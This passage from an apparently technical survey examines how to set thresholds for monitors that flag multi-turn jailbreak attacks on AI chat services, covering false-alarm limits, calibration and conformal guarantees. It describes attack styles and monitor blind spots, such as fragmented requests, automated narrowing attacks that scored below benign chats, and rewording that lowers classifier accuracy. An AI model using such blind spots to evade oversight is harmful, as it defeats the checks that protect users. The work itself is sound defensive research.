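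Mishra and colleagues applied the rule to CRA-Bench, their set of generated conversations. For each detector, they found the threshold that caught 90% of the attacks among 240 validation conversations, then used it on 240 test conversations, half of them benign. The weighted sum of their three signals flagged 80 of the 120 benign conversations, a false positive rate of 0.667. CRA-Net, their small neural network, flagged one, a rate of 0.008. On the imaginary service's 100,000 conversations a day, the weighted sum would produce roughly 67,000 false alerts and CRA-Net roughly 800.

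The same comparison includes a version of the network that received only the drift signal. It ranked every attack above every benign conversation, for an AUC of 1.000, yet all 120 benign conversations exceeded its threshold. Its scores were bunched near 1, and the threshold chosen from the validation data was below all of them. When the ranking is perfect, some threshold separates attacks from benign conversations without error, but the service still has to find it.

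Limiting the false positive rate means working from the benign scores instead. If α is the highest acceptable rate, the threshold is the lowest value that at most a fraction α of benign conversations reach, roughly the 1 − α quantile of their scores. With α at 5%, only one of the twenty benign conversations may raise an alert, so the threshold must be above the second-highest benign score, 0.68. Any threshold above 0.68 and up to 0.72 produces the same alerts and catches five of the ten attacks.

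A service can apply this rule without any labelled attacks. This helps because, as Mishra and colleagues note, production logs usually contain plenty of benign conversations, while attacks are rare and often unlabelled. But unlabelled attacks in the logs can push the threshold too high. With a limit of 0.2% and 10,000 logged conversations, for example, the 20 highest scores determine the threshold, and ten of those might come from unrecognised attacks.

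Mishra and colleagues also compared the two rules directly, on a later version of their benchmark with five types of attack. They used a variant of CRA-Net trained to rely less on features specific to one type. Fixing recall at 90% gave a threshold of 0.476, but all 1,000 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, scored above it, which made the monitor useless. Limiting false positives on those chats to 1% gave a threshold of 0.492, only 0.016 higher. Every attack in the test reached that threshold, and none of the ordinary chats did.

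Their table lists recall at the lower threshold as 90%. This can't have been measured on the same test, because lowering a threshold never reduces the number of attacks caught, so it is presumably the target they set on the validation data. For the original CRA-Net, the change of rule raised the threshold from 0.509 to 0.774, which cut the false positive rate from 80% to 1% or less but lowered recall to 64%.

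F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + missed attacks).

F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.47, where the service catches eight attacks with four false alarms. It is probably popular because it appears to avoid any judgement about the consequences of errors or about workloads. Like precision, F1 depends on the proportion of attacks in the labelled set. If each benign conversation in the example appeared ten times, the threshold with the best F1 would move from 0.47 to 0.86. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason, as misuse is rarer in the world than in a benchmark designed to study it.

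Minimising the total harm from errors requires someone to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the lowest total in the example is equivalent to 14 false alarms, at a threshold of 0.12. Lowering the threshold from 0.33 to 0.12 catches one more attack but adds seven false alarms, so it is worthwhile whenever a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm.

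The last rule sets the threshold by the number of alerts reviewers can read. If the thirty conversations were a day's traffic and the reviewers had time for three, they would read the three that scored 0.86 or higher. At the imaginary service, the corresponding threshold is the score that 300 of the day's 100,000 conversations reach, the 99.7th percentile. The rule needs no labels, but for the same reason it gives no assurance about what is in the queue. On a day without attacks, the reviewers would still get 300 alerts. The service can't wait until midnight to rank the day's conversations, so it must take the percentile from earlier days, and the number of alerts will vary around 300.

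### What a miss costs

The cost rule has a simple derivation. Let *p* be the probability that a conversation is an attack, given its score. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. An alert is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. The expected cost of raising no alert is *p* × C_M. The alert is the cheaper option, or at least no dearer, when

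(1 − *p*) × C_FA ≤ *p* × C_M,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. It falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, if a miss is ten times as bad, and to about 0.001 if a miss is a thousand times as bad. C_M here is the extra loss from missing an attack rather than catching it. It is less than the full harm of the attack if the reviewer often reads the alert too late to prevent it. The eight minutes the reviewer spends on a true alert also reduce C_M slightly.

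The rule works only if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 30% of conversations scored 0.30 are attacks, and likewise for other scores. The invented scores come fairly close. The eleven conversations at 0.50 or above average 0.73, and seven of them (64%) are attacks. The other nineteen average 0.21, and three (16%) are attacks. Applying the cut-off of 0.09 to these scores catches all ten attacks with fifteen false alarms, for a cost of 15, one more than the minimum.

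Suppose another detector reports the square of each score. Its ranking and AUC are the same, and the other four rules would select the same conversations as before. But a squared score reaches 0.09 only if the original score was at least 0.30, so the cost rule now misses the attack that originally scored 0.12, and the total rises to 17. Some scores, such as the running total in a CUSUM or Corll's peak-plus-accumulation score, are not probabilities.

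There are standard ways to convert a score into a probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)),

choosing the constants *a* and *b* so that the curve agrees as well as possible with the labels. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score goes up. It can follow any rising shape but needs more labelled data, because with few conversations each step rests on a handful of labels. Mishra and colleagues suggest either method for setting thresholds. For CRA-Net itself they use temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a single constant before turning it into a probability.

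Calibration on a labelled set carries over that set's share of attacks. An equivalent form of the rule separates the evidence in the score from the base rate. If π is the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = [P(score | attack) / P(score | benign)] × π / (1 − π).

The term in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common the score is among attacks with how common it is among benign conversations. The cost rule then says to alert when

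likelihood ratio ≥ (C_FA / C_M) × (1 − π) / π.

The invented set has ten attacks and twenty benign conversations, so if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If only one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the required ratio rises to about 100, even though a miss is still ten times as bad. Scores of 0.50 or above are 3.5 times as common among the attacks as among the benign conversations, which is well above the 0.2 required in the labelled set but far below the 100 required when attacks are that rare.

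Google DeepMind weights errors by type when it sets thresholds for its Gemini probes, which are trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The researchers choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of a probe's error rates on several validation sets. A miss rate has a weight of 5, and a false positive rate on ordinary prompts unrelated to hacking has a weight of 50. A false positive rate on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, has a weight of only 2 because the researchers accept an occasional false alarm on them.

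According to their list of datasets, however, the validation data included only ordinary prompts and short attacks. The weight of 2 therefore could not have affected the threshold and was used only when they scored the finished probes. The threshold depended on the weights of 50 and 5, so accepting one more percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts was worthwhile only if recall rose by more than ten points.

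These weights apply to rates, so how they weigh a missed attack against a false alarm depends on the base rate, the share of prompts that are attacks. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, one percentage point of false positives is 999 false alarms and ten points of recall is ten attacks. The weights treat these as equal, which makes a missed attack about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If only ten of the 100,000 prompts are attacks, the same weights make a missed attack about 1,000 times as bad. A service that copied the weights without checking how common attacks are in its own traffic would not know which ratio it was using.

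Choosing the threshold that maximises accuracy, the share of all conversations that the detector classifies correctly, treats false alarms and misses as equally bad. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, chose thresholds this way for 13 models that forecast whether a discussion will end in a personal attack. The discussions come from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, and half of those in the dataset ended in an attack. A model raises an alert if its score exceeds the threshold after any comment. The resulting false positive rates were between 33% and 56%. Such rates can maximise accuracy when half the discussions end in an attack, but no moderator of a large forum could work with them.

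Tran and colleagues also recorded how often a model raised an alert and then reversed its forecast by the last comment it saw. With Mistral 7B, 8.1% of all test discussions had such a reversal and stayed civil to the end, and 5.2% had one but did not stay civil. Given the model's other rates, withdrawing those alerts would have removed about 47% of the false alarms and 14% of the true ones. A service whose alerts wait in a queue could consider such a rule. On the monitored AI service, though, a user who has already obtained the harmful answer may well change the subject, and the score would then fall even though the alert was correct.

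### Two thresholds under one limit

Many services will want to use an escalation threshold and a shift threshold together, raising an alert if a conversation reaches either. False alarms from both add to the same total, so the service has to choose the two thresholds together. The simplest method is a grid search, which tries every combination of candidate values, discards those that produce too many false alarms and keeps the remaining one with the highest recall.

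This invented test contains 100 attacks and 10,000 benign conversations. An imaginary service wants a false positive rate of at most 0.2%, or 20 of the 10,000, which would leave its reviewers time for about 100 real attacks a day. Each cell gives the number of attacks caught, then the number of false alarms.

| Escalation threshold | No shift alerts | Shift threshold 0.9 | Shift threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
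| 0.7 | 58 / 19 | 63 / 21 | 68 / 25 |
| 0.8 | 52 / 11 | 58 / 13 | 64 / 18 |
| 0.9 | 40 / 5 | 47 / 8 | 54 / 13 |
| No escalation alerts | 0 / 0 | 10 / 3 | 18 / 8 |

The best pair within the limit sets both the escalation and shift thresholds at 0.8, which catches 64 attacks with 18 false alarms. A service that set the escalation threshold by itself would have chosen 0.7, which catches 58 attacks with 19 false alarms, nearly the whole allowance. If it had also set the shift threshold by itself, at 0.8 with 8 false alarms, each threshold would have met the limit separately, but together they would have exceeded it with 25. The total is 25 rather than 27 because two benign conversations reach both thresholds, and each conversation raises only one alert.

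An alternative to maximising recall is to minimise the expected time to detection under a limit on false positives, as Mishra and colleagues recommend. This suits a service that has to intervene before the conversation ends. Searching over signal weights can also show that a signal isn't worth including. When Mishra and colleagues did this for their three signals on the five-type benchmark, the best combination gave drift no weight and the compliance signal 95%. The AUC on the test set rose from 0.523 with the default weights to 0.784.

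Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a single score. A prompt below the lower threshold passes, one above the upper threshold raises an alert, and a larger model judges those in between. They choose the pair by trying the possible combinations on validation data. In their test, sending 8% of prompts to the larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or the larger model alone, although the error bars were wide. At the imaginary service, 8% would be 8,000 conversations a day, too many for people to judge in place of the larger model.

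### Tied scores and sudden jumps

A small change to a threshold or a scoring constant can have a large effect when many conversations have exactly the same score. For example, Corll varied the constant that multiplies the match ratio (the share of suspicious turns) from 0.15 to 0.65. Between 0.375 and 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8% (about 73 more attacks raised an alert), while the false positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19% (about eight more benign conversations).

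The jump comes from conversations in which every turn matches a single category with a weight of 0.3, such as probing. The peak is then 0.3 and the match ratio is 1, so the score is 0.3 plus the constant. With the constant at 0.375, the score is 0.675, just under the threshold of 0.7. Raising the constant to 0.400 brings the score to exactly 0.700, and all attacks of this kind cross the threshold together.

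Corll calls this a phase transition, but it results as much from how the test attacks were built as from the formula. Many of them draw on a single category, so they get the same score. Real attackers would presumably mix suspicious and ordinary messages and get more varied scores, so recall would rise gradually. With the constant at its final value of 0.45, the single-category attacks score 0.75, so an operator who raised the threshold from 0.75 to 0.76 to reduce reading would miss all of them.

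Corll chose a threshold of 0.45 on the grounds that F1 peaks there, at 85.9%, but the preprint's own figures give an F1 of 86.5% at 0.60. Recall at 0.60 was 95.9% and the false positive rate was 1.51%, which works out to 564 attacks caught, 24 missed and 152 false alarms. There may be good reasons to prefer 0.45, such as the 31 fewer false alarms, but they depend on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed attack, which F1 doesn't measure.

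Tied scores can also leave a service with no usable threshold. Pramod and colleagues asked language models to rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and tried to hold the false positive rate to 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one whole number per message, so there was no usable setting between 9 and 10. On attacks split into innocent-looking steps, a threshold of 9 produced false positive rates of about 14%, and a threshold of 10 produced no false positives, with recall of 55%. With some other prompts, the monitor gave the top score to between 10% and 31% of benign conversations, so the service could stay within the limit only by flagging nothing.

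For most of the models, the researchers averaged five ratings per message, which allows scores in steps of 0.2. Even so, when they tightened the limit to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, had no usable threshold. The imaginary service needs a rate one-tenth of that, which would require much finer scores, such as the probability that a classifier assigns to the word "unsafe".

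### Testing a threshold on fresh conversations

A threshold looks better on the conversations used to choose it than on new ones, partly because it fits chance features of that sample. The more combinations a grid search tries, the more likely it is to pick one that did well by chance. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled conversations, then keep it unchanged and measure recall and false positives on another.

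Corll reports doing this, with a separate 20% of the data kept for the final test. The separation can't be confirmed from the preprint, because the chart of the sweep and the final test both list 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations. At a constant of 0.45, both also show a recall of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 1.20%. The collections Corll lists add up to exactly those totals, which leaves no conversations for tuning. The chart may show the test set by mistake, or Corll may have described only the test data. If the sweep did use the test conversations, the 90.8% is an in-sample figure, meaning it was measured on the same data used to choose the settings.

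Pramod and colleagues measured how much results differ between in-sample and held-out thresholds. Their main results use in-sample thresholds. For each measure, they take the best value that any threshold achieves while flagging at most 10% of the benign conversations in the evaluation set. For the held-out version, they set aside 10% of the benign conversations, used the 90% quantile of their scores as the threshold and applied it to the rest. They averaged the results over 500 random splits.

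On the split-up attacks, average recall was 0.002 higher in-sample than held-out with Qwen3.6 as the monitor, and the two figures differed by less than 0.001 with Gemma 4. The share of attacks with a well-timed first flag, neither too early nor too late, was about 0.12 higher in-sample with either model. The order of the monitors also changed. On Gemma 4, a monitor that reads the whole conversation but judges only the agent's current action had a well-timed share of 0.433 in-sample and 0.260 held-out. One that sees only the current message had 0.334 in-sample and 0.327 held-out, so it scored lower than the first monitor in-sample but higher held-out.

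Pramod and colleagues point out that most of this gap is not overfitting in the usual sense. Raising the threshold never increases recall, so the best threshold for recall is the lowest that meets the limit, and both methods aim to select it. But a stricter threshold can improve timing by suppressing an early false start and moving the first flag into the right period. The in-sample method could choose such a threshold, while the held-out method always used the 90% quantile. A fairer comparison would also set aside some attacks and use them to choose the threshold for timing. The held-out figures are still the better guide for a service that sets its threshold from benign conversations alone.

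A single split can also miss its target by much more than the average over 500 splits does. The mean false positive rate was close to 11%, against an intended 10%, because the quantile often fell on a tied score. In the one split reported in detail, the same rule gave 13.0% for one monitor on Gemma 4. On Qwen3.6, a monitor that first extracts suspicious quotations and then judges only those had a false positive rate of 1.3%, and its recall was 54%, compared with 86% at the in-sample threshold. The set-aside part contained only 58 benign conversations. With so few, the false positive rate of a threshold aimed at 10% has a standard error of about four percentage points from chance alone.

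### How much a test can prove

A common way to express this kind of uncertainty is a bootstrap interval. A program draws conversations at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a new set of the same size. It calculates the false positive rate on the new set, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The weighted sum of signals had a false positive rate of 66.7% on CRA-Bench, with an interval of 58.0% to 74.3%.

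Mishra and colleagues' bootstrap intervals are less informative for detectors that raised few false alarms. CRA-Net raised one on 120 benign conversations, and its interval was 0 to 2.5%. A direct calculation shows that the true rate could plausibly be higher, since a detector with a true rate of 3.9% would still raise at most one false alarm in about one in twenty such tests. GPT-4o-mini, which read the full transcripts, raised none, and its interval was 0 to 0. The bootstrap resamples only the conversations in the test set, so if none of them caused a false alarm, no resample will contain one.

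An interval may also leave out the uncertainty in the threshold itself. Pramod and colleagues include it by choosing a new threshold on each of 2,000 redrawn sets. For the Gemma 4 monitor that sees only the current message, recall on the split-up attacks was 78%, but the interval extended down to 0. In 12% of the redrawn sets, no threshold kept false positives within 10%, and the researchers counted recall on those sets as 0. The interval reaches 0 because of that convention, but it still shows that the monitor was close to having no usable threshold.

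When a test produces no false alarms, a simple calculation can replace the bootstrap. If the true false positive rate is *f*, the probability of seeing no false alarm in *n* independent benign conversations is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when *f* is approximately 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Any rate above 3/*n* would produce at least one false alarm in more than 95% of such tests.

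A test with no false alarms in 1,000 benign conversations is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. At the imaginary service, that is about 300 false alerts a day, which would take up all the reviewers' time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the service would need to test 3,000 benign conversations without a false alarm.

Mishra and colleagues, for example, set a threshold just above the highest score among the 1,000 ShareGPT chats and tested it for false alarms on the same chats. They call it the cleanest threshold they report for actual use, with no false alarms and every attack in the test caught. The rule of three still holds here, because the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds *f* is again (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰⁰. On average, a new chat from the same source would score above the highest of 1,000 earlier ones about once in 1,001 times, so the service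 should expect around 100 false alerts a day even though the threshold produced none in the test.

The same calculation applies to missed attacks. Patil's simulated system caught all 30 of its slowly drifting attacks, which is compatible with missing one in ten. When a test does produce false alarms, the range of possible true rates is wider than people tend to expect. The grid search's 18 false alarms among 10,000 benign conversations are consistent with a true rate from about 0.11% to 0.28%, or 110 to 280 false alerts a day. At 280, the reviewers would have time to read only 20 real attacks.

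All these calculations assume that the labelled conversations are independent, but generated ones often aren't. In the original CRA-Bench, the most common user message appeared 200 times. A hundred conversations that share their wording provide little more evidence than a few would, but the bootstrap and the rule of three count each one separately.

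## Why a threshold fails on other conversations

Labelling more conversations reduces the chance error in a threshold, but not the error that arises when the labelled conversations differ from the service's own. A threshold set on a hundred thousand generated chats about cooking would be very precise for chats about cooking, but it could still be wrong for a service whose users discuss other subjects.

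### Where labelled conversations come from

Generated conversations are the easiest to label, because each one is generated either as an attack or as a benign conversation. But they leave out most of the variety in how people write. Mishra and colleagues built the original CRA-Bench from 75 templates, then had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each and generated the conversations again with the same topics and structure. After CRA-Net was retrained and retested on the new version, its AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.829. On attacks that split a forbidden request into fragments, its AUC fell to 0.42, worse than guessing.

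Red-team collections, which contain attacks by people or programs trying to break a system, are more realistic, but Hu and colleagues found that each collection clusters around a few tactics. In one, most attacks involve a user claiming a false identity, and in another every attack is five turns long. Red-team collections also contain no ordinary users, so researchers take the benign conversations from elsewhere. A detector can then score well by recognising which collection a conversation came from.

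Real logs include ordinary users but very few attacks. When Mishra and colleagues searched 200,000 English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, they found 59 that met their definition of an escalating attack. Researchers often treat the rest of such a log as benign without reading it. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, checked a "benign" WildChat sample by hand and found jailbreak templates and role-play tests of the model's safety rules. Hu and colleagues also took their benign conversations from WildChat, so some of the 231 alerts counted as false alarms in their test may have been correct.

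Nearly all of the real benign conversations in Hu and colleagues' test come from the same four public collections as the training data. They removed test conversations that shared an opening or closing passage with a training conversation. This prevents memorisation, but the remaining conversations still broadly resemble the training data. The false positive rate of 2.8% could therefore be higher on a service whose users write differently.

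Labels can also come from another AI model's ratings, which then need their own threshold. Sheta and colleagues had a judge model rate each reply and required a score of 0.9 to count an automated attack as successful. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, used a different judge and required 0.8. They acknowledge not testing how much their results depend on the judge or the threshold.

### When labellers disagree

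Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 conversations and each finds ten attacks, but only five are the same. They agree on 99% of the conversations, mostly because nearly all are obviously benign. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₑ is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, so κ is only about 0.49, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Mishra and colleagues compared keyword labels for refusals with Llama Guard 3 and found a κ of 0.00.

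Suppose a detector flags exactly the 15 conversations that at least one reviewer called an attack. By the first reviewer's labels, five of those alerts are false, a false positive rate of 0.5%, or about 500 false alerts a day on the imaginary service. If either reviewer's label is enough to count a conversation as an attack, none of the alerts are false. A service can't confirm a false positive rate of 0.2% when its reviewers disagree about 1% of conversations.

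The reviewers also need to know whether they are labelling the whole conversation or the turn where the attack starts. A label on the whole conversation is quicker and less open to dispute, and it is enough to measure recall and the false positive rate. But with only that label, an alert at turn 2 counts as correct even if the attack began at turn 9, so measuring time to detection requires labelling the starting turn.

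In a generated conversation, the starting turn is known. Mishra and colleagues' template for fragmented requests begins with harmless questions, and they mark the first fragment as the start. When a real conversation escalates gradually, two reviewers may agree that it is an attack but choose starting turns several messages apart. A service could have reviewers mark the earliest and latest plausible starting turns, then report the time to detection from each.

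Mishra and colleagues train on whole-conversation labels, which mark every turn of an attack as "attack", including the harmless opening. They give early turns less weight to limit the effect of this mislabeling, but a detector trained this way may still learn that certain innocent openings are suspicious.

### The same threshold on generated and real chats

Sheta and colleagues measured how badly a threshold can fail when the benign conversations change and the attacks stay the same. Their detector, GradSafe, uses a model's gradient, which describes how the model's internal parameters would have to change to make a given reply more likely. When that reply begins with "Sure", unsafe requests tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions. GradSafe scores a message by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient for a set of known unsafe requests.

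GradSafe was designed for single prompts. To apply it to conversations, Sheta and colleagues scored each run of up to three consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They also tried scoring all the user's messages together as one text. The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, and the model was Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

Sheta and colleagues used two sets of benign conversations. One contained 183 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro generated on subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. The other contained 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, sampled to match the lengths of the attacks. The researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 on the generated set and applied it unchanged to the real one.

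| Method | Benign set | AUC | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-message window | Generated | 0.984 | 8.7% |
| Three-message window | Real | 0.761 | 90.9% |
| All messages together | Generated | 0.978 | 15.3% |
| All messages together | Real | 0.738 | 90.7% |

At 90.9%, the imaginary service would get about 90,000 false alerts a day.

The two benign sets also differ in length, but this can't account for most of the increase. Most of the generated conversations have only two turns, and longer conversations have more windows and therefore more chances of a high score. However, 740 of the 2,000 real conversations had only two or three user turns. Even if the detector flagged all 1,260 longer ones, it must have flagged at least 557 of the 740 short ones, or 75%, to reach 90.9% overall. The jailbreak attempts hidden in the WildChat sample could explain the result only if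 they made up most of the sample.

Choosing the threshold on real conversations can fix the number of alerts, but it can't separate attacks from benign conversations that have the same scores. The three-message window caught 40% of the attacks when the false positive rate was held to 10% on the WildChat sample. Scoring each message separately did best, with an AUC of 0.810, and caught 51% at the same false positive rate. Sheta and colleagues attribute the difference to dilution, in which adding harmless messages to the text moves its gradient away from the unsafe direction.

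### Other attacks and other models

Sheta and colleagues then replaced the human-written attacks with automated ones, in which another AI model starts from a neutral question and narrows the subject step by step. Of 200 attempts, 149 succeeded and the other 51 stopped because of a technical limit. The AUC for the successful attacks against the same WildChat conversations was 0.502 for single messages and 0.305 for the three-message window. With the three-message window, the attacks tended to score lower than ordinary chats.

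The users' messages in these attacks are polite and formal, and the harmful content appears mainly in the model's replies, which GradSafe doesn't read. Length may also have contributed, because the successful attacks averaged only 3.1 user turns and so had fewer chances of a high score than many of the benign conversations. But the reversal also appeared, with an AUC of 0.316, when the detector scored all the user's messages together, which gives each conversation only one score.

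Each of the 51 failed, unfinished attacks left only the original harmful request, a single blunt message. Including those requests raised the AUC for single messages from 0.502 to 0.586, so Sheta and colleagues left them out.

The detector also failed on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, even though Sheta and colleagues computed a new unsafe direction for it. On the human-written attacks, its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.59 however the messages were grouped. With the three-message window, the threshold from Llama flagged 69% of benign conversations. A new threshold for Qwen would reduce the false alarms, but at a 10% false positive rate the detector caught only 10% to 15% of attacks, little more than the 10% that random flagging would catch. The best grouping also changed, from single messages on Llama to all messages together on Qwen.

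A detector that learns from examples has similar trouble with unfamiliar attacks. Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on two of the three attack types in the original CRA-Bench and tested it on the third. When the third type was gradual wearing-down of refusals, CRA-Net ranked every attack above every benign conversation. Its AUC was 0.447 on fragmented requests and 0.000 on attempts to gather information about a person, and for both of these the threshold from the training types flagged every benign conversation. Training on more attack types helped somewhat, raising the average AUC on an unseen type in the paraphrased benchmark from 0.384 with two training types to 0.628 with four.

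A threshold can also be too high for new conversations. CRA-Net, trained only on generated data, had an AUC of 0.919 on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats. Mishra and colleagues present this as successful transfer, but at the threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, CRA-Net caught 21% and flagged 1.8% of the chats. Catching 90% would have required flagging 16% of the chats. The AUC itself may be too high, because the attacks and the chats came from different collections and CRA-Net's inputs include the length of each reply.

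### Length as a shortcut

A poor detector can score perfectly on CoSafe, the collection that supplied those 750 attacks. In the version that Mishra and colleagues tested, all 750 gradual attacks have three user turns, and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one. Counting turns therefore separates the groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. The weighted sum of drift, accumulation and compliance scored 0.9999, which is no evidence that it measures anything beyond length.

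GPT-4o-mini, given the full transcripts, had an AUC of only 0.659. That is reasonable, because the comparison group includes many direct, single-message attacks, so a reader looking for harmful requests would find them in both groups.

Mishra and colleagues then compared the 750 attacks with 132 ordinary three-turn chats from ShareGPT, and the AUC of the weighted sum fell to 0.083. Nearly all the ordinary chats scored higher than the attacks because they changed subject more. A threshold of 0.018, which had caught at least 90% of CoSafe attacks with no false alarms in the comparison group, flagged all 120 chats in an earlier ShareGPT sample.

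Ozmen and Majumdar found the same shortcut in their own data. They ran 7,525 automated attacks on four models and tried to predict which would succeed from the path each conversation took through embedding space. The AUC was 0.991, but successful attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks continued to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because the total distance travelled grows with every turn and so still reflected the conversation's length.

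When they used only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. To estimate how much of the original result came from length, they assumed that the features follow bell curves and that length and shape are independent. The AUC is then

AUC = Φ(*d*′ / √2),

where *d*′ is the distance between the two groups' means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC of 0.991 corresponds to a *d*′ of 3.35, and 0.70 to 0.74. Under these assumptions the squares of the separate contributions add up, so length accounts for (3.35² − 0.74²) / 3.35², or about 95%.

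This estimate compares two different samples. Based on their percentages, the six-turn sample kept nearly all the failed attacks but only about 640 of some 5,240 successful ones, because most of the successful attacks had ended earlier. The slower successful attacks may be harder to tell from failed ones for reasons unrelated to length. The successful and failed groups both consist of attacks, so even the AUC of 0.70 doesn't measure how well the method would distinguish an attack from an ordinary conversation.

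### Hard negatives

One remedy is to add hard negatives, which are benign conversations that share features with attacks. Hu and colleagues generated conversations that become steadily more complex, include polite follow-up questions or run for many turns, and used them in both training and testing. A detector that flags conversations only for length or rising complexity will then raise false alarms that show up in training and testing. In their tests, a version of the network that compared summaries of turns without going back to the exact words had a false positive rate of 5.1%, against 2.8% for the full network. They attribute the difference to benign instructional conversations whose structure resembles an attack.

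Hard negatives can distort a threshold if they make up a larger share of the test set than of real traffic. Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary conversations and 15% of hard negatives. If hard negatives make up 20% of the test set, the measured false positive rate is 3.8%. If they make up 2% of real traffic, the true rate is 1.3%. A threshold chosen to bring the test figure down would then miss attacks unnecessarily. It is better to report the two rates separately and set the threshold on conversations in their natural proportions.

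### Recalibrating on public chats

When Mishra and colleagues reset the threshold of one CRA-Net variant on ShareGPT chats, the false alarms on those chats disappeared and the monitor still caught every generated attack. This is strong evidence that the original threshold was set wrong, but weaker evidence about recall, because CRA-Net's threshold performed very differently on attacks written by people.

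The ShareGPT chats are also easier to classify than a service's own traffic. Mishra and colleagues removed chats containing unsafe keywords and kept only those with 2 to 16 user turns. The keyword filter removes attacks, but it also removes harmless conversations that often cause false alarms, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. If such conversations make up 2% of the imaginary service's traffic and the threshold flags a tenth of them, the service gets 200 extra false alerts a day that could not have shown up in the test. People also chose which chats to share on ShareGPT, and a company's support assistant or tutoring system will attract different conversations. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the false positive rate on customer logs.

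The share of the same chats that is flagged also depends on which generated conversations were used to set the threshold. CRA-Net flagged 20% of the ShareGPT chats when its threshold was set on the paraphrased benchmark. For the original benchmark, the preprint reports 11.6% in the text and 0% in a table, so the size of the change is uncertain.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is a way of setting a threshold from benign conversations that comes with a mathematical guarantee. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tests it on language-model classifiers, using only examples that someone has confirmed to be legitimate. The service scores *n* such conversations with a fixed detector. For a new conversation with score *s*, the conformal p-value is

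*p* = (1 + number of the *n* scores that are at least *s*) / (*n* + 1),

and the service raises an alert if *p* is no greater than the chosen limit α.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new conversation is benign and comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. With 1,000 confirmed conversations and a limit of 0.2%, the rule raises an alert only if the new score is higher than the second-highest earlier one. The probability that the new score ranks first or second out of 1,001 is 2/1,001, or just under 0.2%. This holds for any detector, however its scores are distributed, and ties can only make alerts rarer. If the limit is below 1/(*n* + 1), the rule never raises an alert, so a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 confirmed conversations.

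The guarantee applies to the average over all possible samples of 1,000 conversations, so the false positive rate from any one sample can be higher. If the conversations are independent and the scores have no ties, about one in twenty services that followed this rule would have an actual false positive rate of 0.47% or more. At the imaginary service, a rate of 0.47% means 470 false alerts a day. With samples of 10,000 conversations, the 0.47% falls to 0.28%.

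The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also an average over different kinds of user. It could be 5% for nurses and close to zero for everyone else. The guarantee does not cover recall. *ConformalGuard* notes that calibration does not change the order in which the detector ranks conversations.

Calibrating on attacks instead would limit the share of attacks missed. A robotics paper, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), uses a similar calibration to limit how often a robot accepts an action that would cause a spill, and treats a whole trajectory as one example. A chat service should count each conversation as one example, because turns from the same conversation resemble each other.

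Both versions assume that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them would have been equally likely. *SAFER* (2025), which applies conformal methods to filtering language models' answers, states the same condition. A change in the users breaks this assumption for benign conversations. Suppose the imaginary service has a false positive rate of exactly 0.2%, and then a hospital starts using it and accounts for 5,000 of the 100,000 daily conversations. If 4% of the hospital's conversations exceed the threshold, false alerts rise from 200 to 390 a day, more than the reviewers can read.

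When attackers change their methods, a limit on false positives still holds because it concerns only benign conversations, but recall can collapse without any change in the false alarms. A limit on missed attacks stops holding, because attackers who notice what gets blocked will try something else. Rewording alone can lower a classifier's accuracy. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on ordinary prompts assigned 79% of them to the right risk category, but only 59% of prompts rewritten to evade a safeguard.

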